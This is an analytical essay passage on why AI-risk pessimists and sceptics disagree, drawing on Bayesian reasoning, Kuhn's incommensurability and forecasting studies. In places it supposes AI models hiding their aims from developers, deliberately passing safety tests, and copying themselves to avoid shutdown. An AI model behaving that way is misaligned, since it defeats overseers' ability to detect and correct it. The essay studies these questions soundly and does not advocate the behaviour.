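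The same thing can happen in the dispute about AI. Let E be the event that a year of tests finds no leading model hiding its aims from its developers. Let A be the auxiliary assumption that today's models are capable enough for bad goals to show up in such tests. In this example, with invented figures, the pessimist and the sceptic agree that H and A are independent, and that E has a probability of 0.15 if both are true and 0.95 if either is false. If A is false, the tests can't find the problem even when it exists. The pessimist gives A a probability of about 0.06 and the sceptic gives it about 0.81. Averaging over A, the probability of E given H is then 0.9 for the pessimist and 0.3 for the sceptic.

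| | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H before the tests | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of A before the tests | 6.25% | 81.25% |
| Probability of E if H is true | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probability of E if H is false | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Forecast of E | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Probability of H after E | 89.5% | 3.4% |
| Probability of A after E | 1.6% | 79.9% |

After a clean year, the pessimist's odds on H are 9 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95), or about 8.5, and the sceptic's are one-ninth × (0.30 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.035. The gap between their probabilities for H has grown from 80 percentage points to 86, although they saw the same result and both reasoned correctly. The pessimist explains the result by rejecting the assumption, which he never believed, while the sceptic takes it as evidence against H.

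Their forecasts of E differ by only 2 points, so neither would have bothered to bet on it. But the event was quite informative. If the tests had found a model hiding its aims, the pessimist's probability would have risen to about 95 per cent and the sceptic's from 10 to about 61 per cent.

Disagreement about likelihoods doesn't always leave two people with nothing to bet on. With other figures it can push their forecasts far apart, as in the first section, where they differed by 32 points. Here the forecasts nearly match because both people expect good behaviour, though for different reasons. Differing priors and standards of evidence therefore explain the lack of bets only if both sides also expect the same near future, as the last section's view holds. By themselves, they better explain why years of shared evidence failed to bring the camps together than why the camps lacked bets beforehand.

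It does suggest another place to look for bets. In the example, the two people are 75 points apart on A, which concerns present rather than future systems. To bet on A, they would need a way to find out whether a test can detect bad goals, for instance by deliberately training such goals into a model and asking a separate team to find them. But they would also need to agree that a planted goal resembles one that arises by accident, which is a further auxiliary assumption.

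### Choosing comparisons

People often get their likelihoods from a reference class, a set of past cases that they think resemble the new one. Someone who compares AI with aircraft and medicines, which became safer as their makers found and fixed faults, sees a fault that a laboratory finds in testing as an ordinary step in that process. Someone who compares AI with a new species, or with an embezzler who behaves well under supervision, sees the same fault as an early sign of a problem that will get worse.

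Priors and standards of evidence are less separate than they sound, because a single choice of reference class can produce both an unusual prior and an unusual reading of the evidence. If most cases in the class ended well, H starts with a low probability, and each repaired fault fits the pattern. Each reading can be sensible given its reference class, so the disagreement shifts to which cases AI resembles, and no past case is close enough to settle that.

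### When opposite conclusions are rational

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp work out when people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same observation. They imagine that Smith and Jones leave a chess game unfinished, and two passers-by, Alice and Bob, agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is better.

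In this analysis, people agree on how the factors are connected and how likely each observation is given those factors, and differ only in their priors. If the observation depends on the hypothesis alone, everyone must update in the same direction. If another factor also affects the observation, people with different beliefs about that factor can update in opposite directions. For Alice and Bob, that factor is who has the white pieces, and in the AI example it is A. So the claim that only priors differ can be true, as long as it covers priors about auxiliary assumptions as well as about H.

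The pessimist and sceptic in the table both become less confident of H, which Jern and colleagues call parallel updating rather than polarisation. Nielsen and Stewart also use a broader definition, under which people polarise if the largest gap between their probabilities for any event grows, as it does here. A small change would make the two move in opposite directions. If the pessimist thought that a dangerous AI would take special care to pass tests, and so gave E a probability of 0.98 under H, a clean year would raise his confidence in H from 90 per cent to 90.3.

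Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to experiments including one from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became surer of their views. One possible explanation is that people on each side believe most researchers disagree with them, and that research is reliable if the consensus is right but no better than a coin toss if it is wrong. They would then take conflicting results as a sign that the consensus is wrong and they are right. With Jern and colleagues' figures, a supporter who starts out 80 per cent confident that the death penalty deters crime rises to about 88, and an opponent who starts at 20 falls to about 12. Pessimists who distrust the AI industry and sceptics who distrust the safety community could each read mixed results about AI in this way.

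In a 1991 study closer to the dispute about AI, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views on its safety. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns and care whether people contain them, while opponents treat any breakdown as a sign of danger. The alignment camps react in much the same way when a company announces that it caught a model misbehaving before release.

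Jern and colleagues couldn't rule out these explanations, but they don't claim that the people in the experiments reasoned this way. When they generated random probabilities for the three kinds of network that allow divergence, about 5 to 12 per cent of trials produced it, so rational people can diverge but typically don't.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) raises a more serious difficulty. By the averaging rule in the last section, a Bayesian can't expect new evidence to make him surer on balance. The sceptic in the table follows this rule, since he expects an 88.5 per cent chance of falling to 3.4 per cent and an 11.5 per cent chance of rising to 60.9, which average out at his current 10. A camp whose members could tell beforehand that next year's news would leave them surer, whatever it was, would break the rule. Dorst thinks that predictable polarisation can still be rational when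 evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how one should respond to it, but his argument gives up some of the standard assumptions. The convergence theorems rest on the standard account, so a defender of the strong view can't easily use both those theorems and Dorst's argument.

### Whether the evidence is shared

These arguments all assume that the two sides have the same information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

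Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss catastrophe.

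Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival, and the pessimists' case depends on it. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AIs more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than software. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

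The survey supports a weaker conclusion. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about overstated risk, and with 111 people the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.04 and −0.4. Worry may lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Many of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in that field. They know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so a handful of them could produce part of the correlation. The response rate was about 10 per cent, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

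Some of Field's other results count against ignorance as the main cause. About half the respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although most didn't know the term for the idea. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The reading had no statistically significant effect. However, a few minutes with one excerpt is a weak test of what thorough knowledge of the arguments would do, and only 87 people continued the survey after it.

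The most concerned respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group may lack knowledge the other has. One respondent thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Taken literally, that view gives zero probability to a possibility that both pessimists and gradualists take seriously, so the convergence theorems give no reason to expect agreement with someone who holds it.

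Learning about instrumental convergence is also different from observing an event, because instrumental convergence is an argument. The Bayesian theorems assume that people have already thought through every argument. Two people can have seen the same models and incidents and still disagree because only one of them has followed a line of reasoning to its end. Explaining that reasoning would resolve their disagreement in a way that more data or a bet would not.

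Many of the experts in the survey may be unfamiliar with the other side's arguments, but that can't be true of the people who argue about AI risk in public. Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay after reading the pessimists' book, and Christiano has debated Yudkowsky for years.

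## The view that the theories are incommensurable

Barnett and Christiano know the pessimists' arguments well, yet each side still accuses the other of missing the point. The two sides may mean different things by "alignment" or "goal", or disagree about what makes a theory good. If so, they could read the same essays and still be unable to write down a bet. Philosophers of science call theories that differ in these ways incommensurable, a term from Greek geometry for lengths that no common unit measures exactly, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

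### What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought the word "incommensurable" into general use in the philosophy of science in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces Kuhn's idea to the 1940s, when he was a graduate student in physics. Passages of Aristotle looked like nonsense to him until he realized that Aristotle's "motion" covered growth and decay as well as movement from place to place. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he argued that supporters of rival paradigms (the theories, methods and model problems that a scientific community shares) always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes.

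Kuhn described three kinds of difference between incommensurable theories. They can use the same word with different meanings. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Their supporters can also have different standards for a good theory. Many followers of Aristotle and Descartes rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, which they thought any theory of mechanics had to do. Newton's followers came to regard the question as unscientific. Finally, supporters of different theories can see the same thing differently. A Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a body held back from falling. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, calls these the semantic, methodological and perceptual components, and notes that Feyerabend's version covered only the semantic one.

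Feyerabend held that a theory fixes the meaning even of the sentences people use to test it. An Aristotelian who says "the ball fell" means that its impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it. If one said the ball fell and the other said it didn't, they would not strictly contradict each other. Feyerabend limited this claim to theories that apply to everything, such as Newton's mechanics.

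Kuhn and Feyerabend both denied that incommensurable theories are beyond comparison, so on their account incommensurability need not prevent bets between people who hold such theories. Feyerabend's favourite example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Scientists had known about it for decades, but it became evidence against the older theory of heat only after Einstein used the rival theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to predict the statistics of the jittering. Feyerabend concluded that an incommensurable rival can make an established theory easier to test.

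In Kuhn's later, narrower version of his claim, a theory sorts things into kinds, and two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. Two theories are incommensurable when a kind in one partly overlaps a kind in the other. Only a few terms, which people have to learn together, can't be translated, and anyone can learn both vocabularies, as a bilingual speaker does. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers disagreed about what a planet is, but both could say where Mars would appear in the sky on a given night, so they could have bet on it. If Kuhn's later version applies to AI, it can explain a shortage of bets only where the untranslatable words are needed to describe the event people would bet on.

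### The case for alignment

If a chatbot gives thoughtful answers to moral questions and refuses to help with a murder, Barnett and colleagues would count this as progress in alignment, since they judge alignment largely by how models behave. Soares counts skill at moral questions as a capability and reserves "alignment" for what a system would pursue if nobody could stop it. The two sides put the same behaviour into mutually exclusive categories, so one side sees alignment improve with every new model, while the other may see no alignment in any of them.

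The words "goal" and "consequentialist" cause similar trouble. Pessimists call a system a consequentialist if it chooses actions for their results, and Yudkowsky thinks any system able to finish long, difficult projects must be one to some degree. On this view, a capable enough AI has goals whether or not anyone trained it to have them. Someone who thinks of a language model as a large collection of learned habits may use "goal" as shorthand for those habits, in which case the model has the goals its training gave it and no hidden ones behind them. Both sides can truthfully say that training shapes a model's goals and still draw opposite conclusions.

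The meanings of these words also depend on one another. For pessimists, an aligned AI is one with the right goals, a goal is what a consequentialist pursues, and consequentialism is a large part of what they mean by powerful intelligence. Kuhn similarly thought that students have to learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, so nobody can change the meaning of one without changing the others.

The camps also judge theories differently. Kuhn thought that all scientists value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that they weigh these standards differently and no rule determines who is right. Yudkowsky gives great weight to explaining many familiar facts with one simple idea. In an early essay he pointed out that nineteenth-century evolutionary theory made no quantitative predictions and contradicted the physics of its day, but the people who accepted it were right.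 He called the demand for advance predictions "a moral custom and not a theorem", useful because it stops people from adjusting a theory after the fact. He admitted that Darwin's successors had often made mistakes without it.

Christiano gives more weight to forecasts. In the debate after his 2021 offer to bet, people even disagreed about what counts as a track record. Yudkowsky claimed that events had vindicated his early judgement that AI would be important. One critic answered that such claims were too vague to score and that only numerical forecasts count. A defender replied that the chemist Linus Pauling's track record includes both his discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, although he never put a probability on either.

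A difference in standards would help explain why arguments persuade so few people, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from betting. A person can prefer deep explanations to forecasting records and still say how likely an event is. Disputed words don't prevent bets either, unless the camps need those words to describe what they expect to happen.

### Which quantity should be smooth

Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous, but in 2021 he and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on what should be continuous. Christiano talked about revenue, investment and benchmark scores. Yudkowsky talked about what AI systems would suddenly be able to do, and described a jump in profits as something "you care about and I shrug about" until the world ends.

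They argued at length about GPT-3. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word, and perplexity had fallen smoothly as models grew. One participant said that this had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. People were shocked that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, he or she argued, and nobody had said beforehand which perplexity score would bring that ability. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, not whether their brain size has stayed on trend. He called the gradualist argument a kind of shell game, in which someone responds to a jump in abilities by pointing to a smooth trend underneath, and the audience leaves expecting abilities to improve smoothly.

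Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its score on any test then in use. Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answered that the milestones that matter are often hard to define even after they have happened.

Both descriptions can be true of the same system. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a mistake on any step can ruin it, and an AI's chance of making a mistake on each step halves every year.

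| Year | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 53% |

Someone who watches the middle column sees a steady trend, while someone who watches the last sees an AI that was useless for the project until year 2 and then quickly became good at it. They can agree about every number and still argue about whether progress was continuous. Their descriptions are translatable, because a simple formula turns one column into the other. For real systems nobody knows the formula, so Yudkowsky can infer little about the events he cares about from a confident forecast of perplexity. Research could reduce this ignorance about how the two measurements are related.

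Another critic objected that Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields depends on how one defines the field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on balloons and airships. If a small team built a dangerous AI with some new technique, a gradualist could say that few people had been working on that technique, even though AI as a whole was crowded, and so claim that his theory still held.

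Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, and that in important areas people notice it and invest heavily well before it overtakes the old one. He would therefore be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at any task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. His reply makes the claim harder to rescue in this way because it defines the field by the task, which, unlike the technique, everyone can see in advance.

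Christiano also gave way when the data went against him. He had said that a one-year doubling of world output without an earlier four-year doubling would be faster than any historical precedent. Someone pointed out that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents, from around the time people took up farming, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano doubted the figures but conceded that his claim had probably been wrong. People whose theories share no measure could hardly correct each other like this.

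### Understanding values and caring about them

In October 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that pessimists had once thought a major difficulty would be specifying human values well enough for a machine to tell good outcomes from bad ones. When asked whether an outcome would be good, GPT-4 answered about as sensibly as an ordinary person, in words anyone could check. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than the pessimists expected and that they should be somewhat more hopeful. He said he wasn't accusing them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

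Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said their claims had been about what an AI would want, and that getting an AI to value something is different from getting it to understand it. A swindler, for example, can understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it.

The older texts support each side in part. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. A man wishes for his mother to get far away from the centre of a burning building, and the building explodes, throwing her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The story concerns how much a safe instruction has to contain. It can't be a prediction about what AIs will understand, because the device has no mind. But if the amount a safe instruction must contain was an obstacle,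 a program that already contains most of that content and answers questions about it does seem relevant.

A 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky also supports Barnett. In it, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to train an AI on human expressions of happiness, and asks whether the AI would end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. That AI would fail because the concept it learned didn't distinguish a smiling person from a picture of a smile. GPT-4 easily makes that distinction. But Yudkowsky also warned that a badly learned concept could look right in familiar conditions and go wrong only in new ones, and GPT-4's good answers to familiar questions don't rule that out.

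Other texts clearly favour the pessimists. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that it would go ahead because its goal was the one in its code. Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) that even a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". So years before GPT-4, pessimists had written that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. But *The Value Learning Problem* also treats teaching a machine what to value from labelled examples as an open research problem, which is close to the difficulty that Barnett described.

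Both readings can be right if the older texts described more than one obstacle. Suppose a pessimist in 2015 gave developers a 20 per cent chance of getting a usable description of human values and, once they had it, a 10 per cent chance of making a superintelligence act on it, for a 2 per cent chance of success overall. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 8 per cent. Barnett would be right that this was good news, since the chance of success had quadrupled, but the pessimist would still be right to think failure very likely.

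Most of this dispute can therefore be explained without incommensurability. Both sides distinguish understanding human values from caring about them, and they disagree about what some old essays emphasised and how large an obstacle each was. The camps come closer to failing to understand each other when they discuss what would count as an AI caring. Suppose developers train a model to act on its own answers about what is good, and it does so in every test. Someone who uses "goal" for a pattern of behaviour will say that the model now cares about human values. A pessimist will say that it has learned to act as if it cares, and he won't accept that more tests of the same kind could settle the question.

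### The Bayesian reply

Kuhn's critics accused him of making the choice between theories irrational. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon tried to show that Bayes' rule leaves room for the judgement Kuhn described. Kuhn had asked whether rational scientists all follow one rule that gives one answer or each follow different rules. Salmon suggested that they might follow the same rule but put different probabilities into it. On his account, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories raise a theory's prior, and a fruitful theory becomes more probable when it correctly predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. He left scope out because a wider theory gives more information without being more probable.

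In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky gives a high prior to theories that explain a great deal with very little, and Christiano relies more on likelihoods, so their different standards become different probabilities. But this describes the dispute without resolving it. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter in Deborah Mayo's 1996 book on experimental knowledge, argues that the Bayesian approach falls short if the goal is to solve such problems and not merely to reconstruct them. Putting the weight of explanatory depth in the prior doesn't help someone decide how much weight it deserves.

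Salmon himself pointed out a deeper difficulty, which is that calculating a theory's probability after an observation requires knowing how probable the observation would be if the theory were false. The theory could be false because some rival nobody has thought of yet is true, a possibility philosophers call the catchall hypothesis. Salmon thought that estimating the observation's probability under the catchall amounts to guessing the future history of science.

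His remedy is to compare only theories that someone has stated. The ratio of their probabilities depends on their own priors and likelihoods, not on the catchall. In the table below, pessimism and gradualism each start at 30 per cent, and the other 40 per cent goes to unstated theories. The table then adds an observation with a probability of 0.2 under pessimism and 0.6 under gradualism.

| Probability of the observation under the unstated theory | Pessimism afterwards | Gradualism afterwards | Unstated theory afterwards |
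|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Gradualism ends up three times as probable as pessimism in both rows, so the two can be compared without knowing anything about the third. But nobody can say whether gradualism is now probably true, because that does depend on the third. Salmon's own example shows how the better of two theories can still fail. In the 1830s the physicist David Brewster studied dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither of the two main theories, that light is a wave and that it is a stream of particles, could explain them. The wave theory was the better of the two, but the lines were not explained until classical physics was overthrown in the twentieth century.

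The catchall could be ignored if it were improbable enough, but that is hard to believe about AI, given how the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson turned out. In an exchange reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard doubted that anyone could list every hypothesis. L. J. Savage said that one can complete the list by adding "something else", as long as one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. Salmon also reports the philosopher Abner Shimony's view that the catchall usually deserves a fairly high prior, because the theory that eventually succeeds has so often been one that nobody had yet conceived.

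This affects the search for bets. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction have no detailed account of how developers will succeed, but expect someone to find a way. Yudkowsky's "miracle" is the same hypothesis, to which he assigns a lower probability. In the first section's notation, these people reject H without having a value for b, because a solution that nobody has described implies nothing specific about next year's models. Their forecasts must rely on trends, whatever they think about extinction.

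In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman, who also tried to reconcile Kuhn with Bayes, pointed out another problem. When someone states a new theory, a Bayesian has to take its probability out of the share he had kept for unstated theories, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take. A new proposal for aligning AI can therefore change people's views a great deal, and by different amounts, without any new observations. Salmon didn't claim to have dealt with incommensurability. His argument assumes that the two sides share their background knowledge, and he doubted whether that assumption was always safe.

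### Concepts in podcast arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, estimated how often disputes about AI stem from differing concepts. They used language models to break guests' remarks about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value, and added any premises the argument needed but the speaker left unsaid.

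The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, even if the speakers had never met. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched each pair for incompatible premises. They set aside any clash that would disappear if another were settled, which left what the paper calls root divergences. For each type of premise, the table compares its average share of the root divergences with its share of all the premises in the pair. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other types from the total.

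| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Definitions were the rarest source of conflict, but they should have been a common one if the camps mainly talked past each other. The same method found a different pattern when Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, and definitions made up a somewhat larger share of the clashes than of the premises, though that difference could be due to chance. Those speakers disagreed partly about what counts as a genuine human relationship.

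The study is weaker evidence about meanings than about the other types. It counted a divergence only where the models classified two speakers' claims about the same proposition as incompatible. If two guests use "control" in different senses, a model may record a dispute about causes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This shows that the models reported each speaker faithfully, but it doesn't show that the speakers meant the same thing.

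In one of the paper's main examples, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that gradual development can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models traced the two men's disagreement to questions such as whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures. They surely do disagree about those questions, but someone could accept both conclusions, since people manage many things that they can't guarantee they will always control. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how much safety "control" requires.

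### Telling incommensurability from vagueness

People can fix a vague word by agreeing on a definition. "Continuous progress" was vague until Christiano named a quantity and a threshold, and both men could then discuss how likely crossing it was. The theories would look incommensurable if every proposed definition of a word assumed one side's theory. "Goal" is the best candidate for such a word, because a pessimist may reject any definition based on observed behaviour, while a sceptic may accept only such definitions.

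One sign of a real barrier would be informed people repeatedly failing, after long effort, to restate the other side's view in terms that side accepts. The record suggests that they can do it. After the 2021 debates, one reader summarised Yudkowsky's and Christiano's reasoning and wrote that Christiano thought the idea of a structure common to all minds might be incoherent. After talking to someone familiar with Christiano's views, the reader corrected the summary to say that Christiano trusts conclusions drawn from such abstractions less than Yudkowsky does. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also examined how well forecasters understood their opponents.

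Another sign of incommensurability would be that the two sides can't agree on how to judge an event even when they know the details. They did agree on how to judge the Olympiad bet, but the contest's scoring didn't depend on any of the disputed words, much as the position of Mars didn't depend on the meaning of "planet". A harder test would be whether they can agree on when a model has deceived its developers. Each side could read the same 100 records of a model's behaviour and mark the ones that show deception, without seeing the other's marks. If they largely agreed, they could use the word in a bet.

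If the two sides disagreed about which records show deception, each could try to predict the other's marks on a fresh set. Suppose a sceptic marks 10 records as deception and a pessimist marks 40, but each can predict nearly all of the other's choices. They have different concepts of deception, but they are bilingual in Kuhn's sense, and they can bet on how many records a panel of pessimists will mark next year. If neither could learn to predict the other's marks, even after practice and explanation, they would lack a shared description of the event, and careful wording would not produce a bet on it.

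## Would any question that resolves soon bring the camps closer?

Two people can agree on the wording of a bet and still learn nothing about extinction from the result. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find events, most of them due to be settled by 2030, whose outcomes would change their minds. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the best shared question would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical pair.

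### Eight weeks of organised argument

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. To recruit this group, the organisers started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The concerned group's estimates ran from 4 to 65 per cent, so nobody in it was as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky, and the disagreement studied was closer to the one between gradualists and sceptics.

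Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Sceptics read essays arguing for the risk and put questions to specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Participants forecast 33 of them in ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

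Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4 that spring, so part of this small convergence was a response to the news.

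Under the averaging rule from earlier sections, someone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now. One sceptic began at one in a hundred million, but saw about a 50 per cent chance that the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic therefore raised the forecast tenfold, and then settled on one in a million.

### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. *Value of information* is how far one person expects an answer to move their own belief. *Value of discrimination* is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people's beliefs.

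Both rest on the expected log likelihood ratio, the quantity used earlier to measure weak evidence. If an answer moves someone's probability from q to p, and p is right, the expected gain from the answer is:

K(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event the question asks about. The value of information averages the gain over the two possible answers:

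value of information = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U))

Take someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives C a 20 per cent chance. If C happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7. With logarithms to base 10, the two gains are:

K(0.062, 0.25) = 0.0536

K(0.297, 0.25) = 0.0025

value of information = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

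Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to her on the same scale, so the question is worth about 5.2 per cent of the maximum, even though it has a one-in-five chance of lowering her estimate by almost 19 points. The median concerned participant got roughly the same percentage from his or her most informative question on the list, and the median sceptic got 9.5 per cent. A sceptic whose estimate is 1 per cent would get 9.5 per cent from an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening if it raised the estimate to 3.37 per cent when it happened and lowered it to 0.41 per cent when it didn't.

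The percentages matter more than the raw values. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often means more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent. On the raw measure, however, the second move counts about nine times as much as the first. Dividing each raw value by its maximum makes the first move count about six times as much as the second.

For two people with probabilities a and b, the disagreement is K(a, b) + K(b, a), which simplifies to:

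D = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

value of discrimination = D now − [c × D if C happens + (1 − c) × D if it doesn't]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's forecasts of C, found by multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result to a probability. If the formula gives a positive value, the answer should bring the two closer, and if it gives a negative value, the answer should move them further apart.

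### The best shared question

The question that did best was whether, by the end of 2030, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would conclude that leading models can make effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The group could be ARC Evals, now called METR, or any project with similar aims. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, there were 49 for which this question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The next best question ranked first for seven pairs.

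Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15% | |

The compromise forecast gives a yes a 22.2 per cent chance. D is now 0.493 and would be 0.696 after a yes or 0.401 after a no, so its expected value is 0.466, about 5.35 per cent lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage, to 21.5 points. Weighting the two gaps in the last column directly gives 21.7. Either way, the gap is expected to shrink by about one point.

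A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap is expected to narrow on average only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

Almost all of the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about how likely a yes is. By Yael's forecast, her risk estimate must on average stay the same, so if we weight the gaps after a yes and after a no by her 31.5 per cent chance of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15 per cent, it is 20.9. If they had given the question the same probability, they could not have expected the answer to narrow their gap in points at all, as long as it would not change which of them had the higher risk estimate.

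A question that brings two people closer in this way is therefore also one they could bet on. If Yael bought a contract from Blake for $23.25 that paid $100 on a yes, each would expect to make $8.25. The more two people disagree about the question, the more its answer should narrow the gap between them. Flint, a sceptic, gave a yes a 1 per cent chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55. The answer should remove 23 per cent of their disagreement, though even after a no they would still be nearly 23 points apart.

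The question may not resolve as cleanly as these calculations assume. The rules require a finding that covers all three abilities, in the real world or in tests close to it, so if an evaluator found that a model could copy itself but not avoid shutdown, the question would stay open. Each evaluator applies its own standard of what counts as effective, and if evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. One sceptic pointed out that a yes might mean "Yes, but only barely", need not involve harm to anyone, and would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

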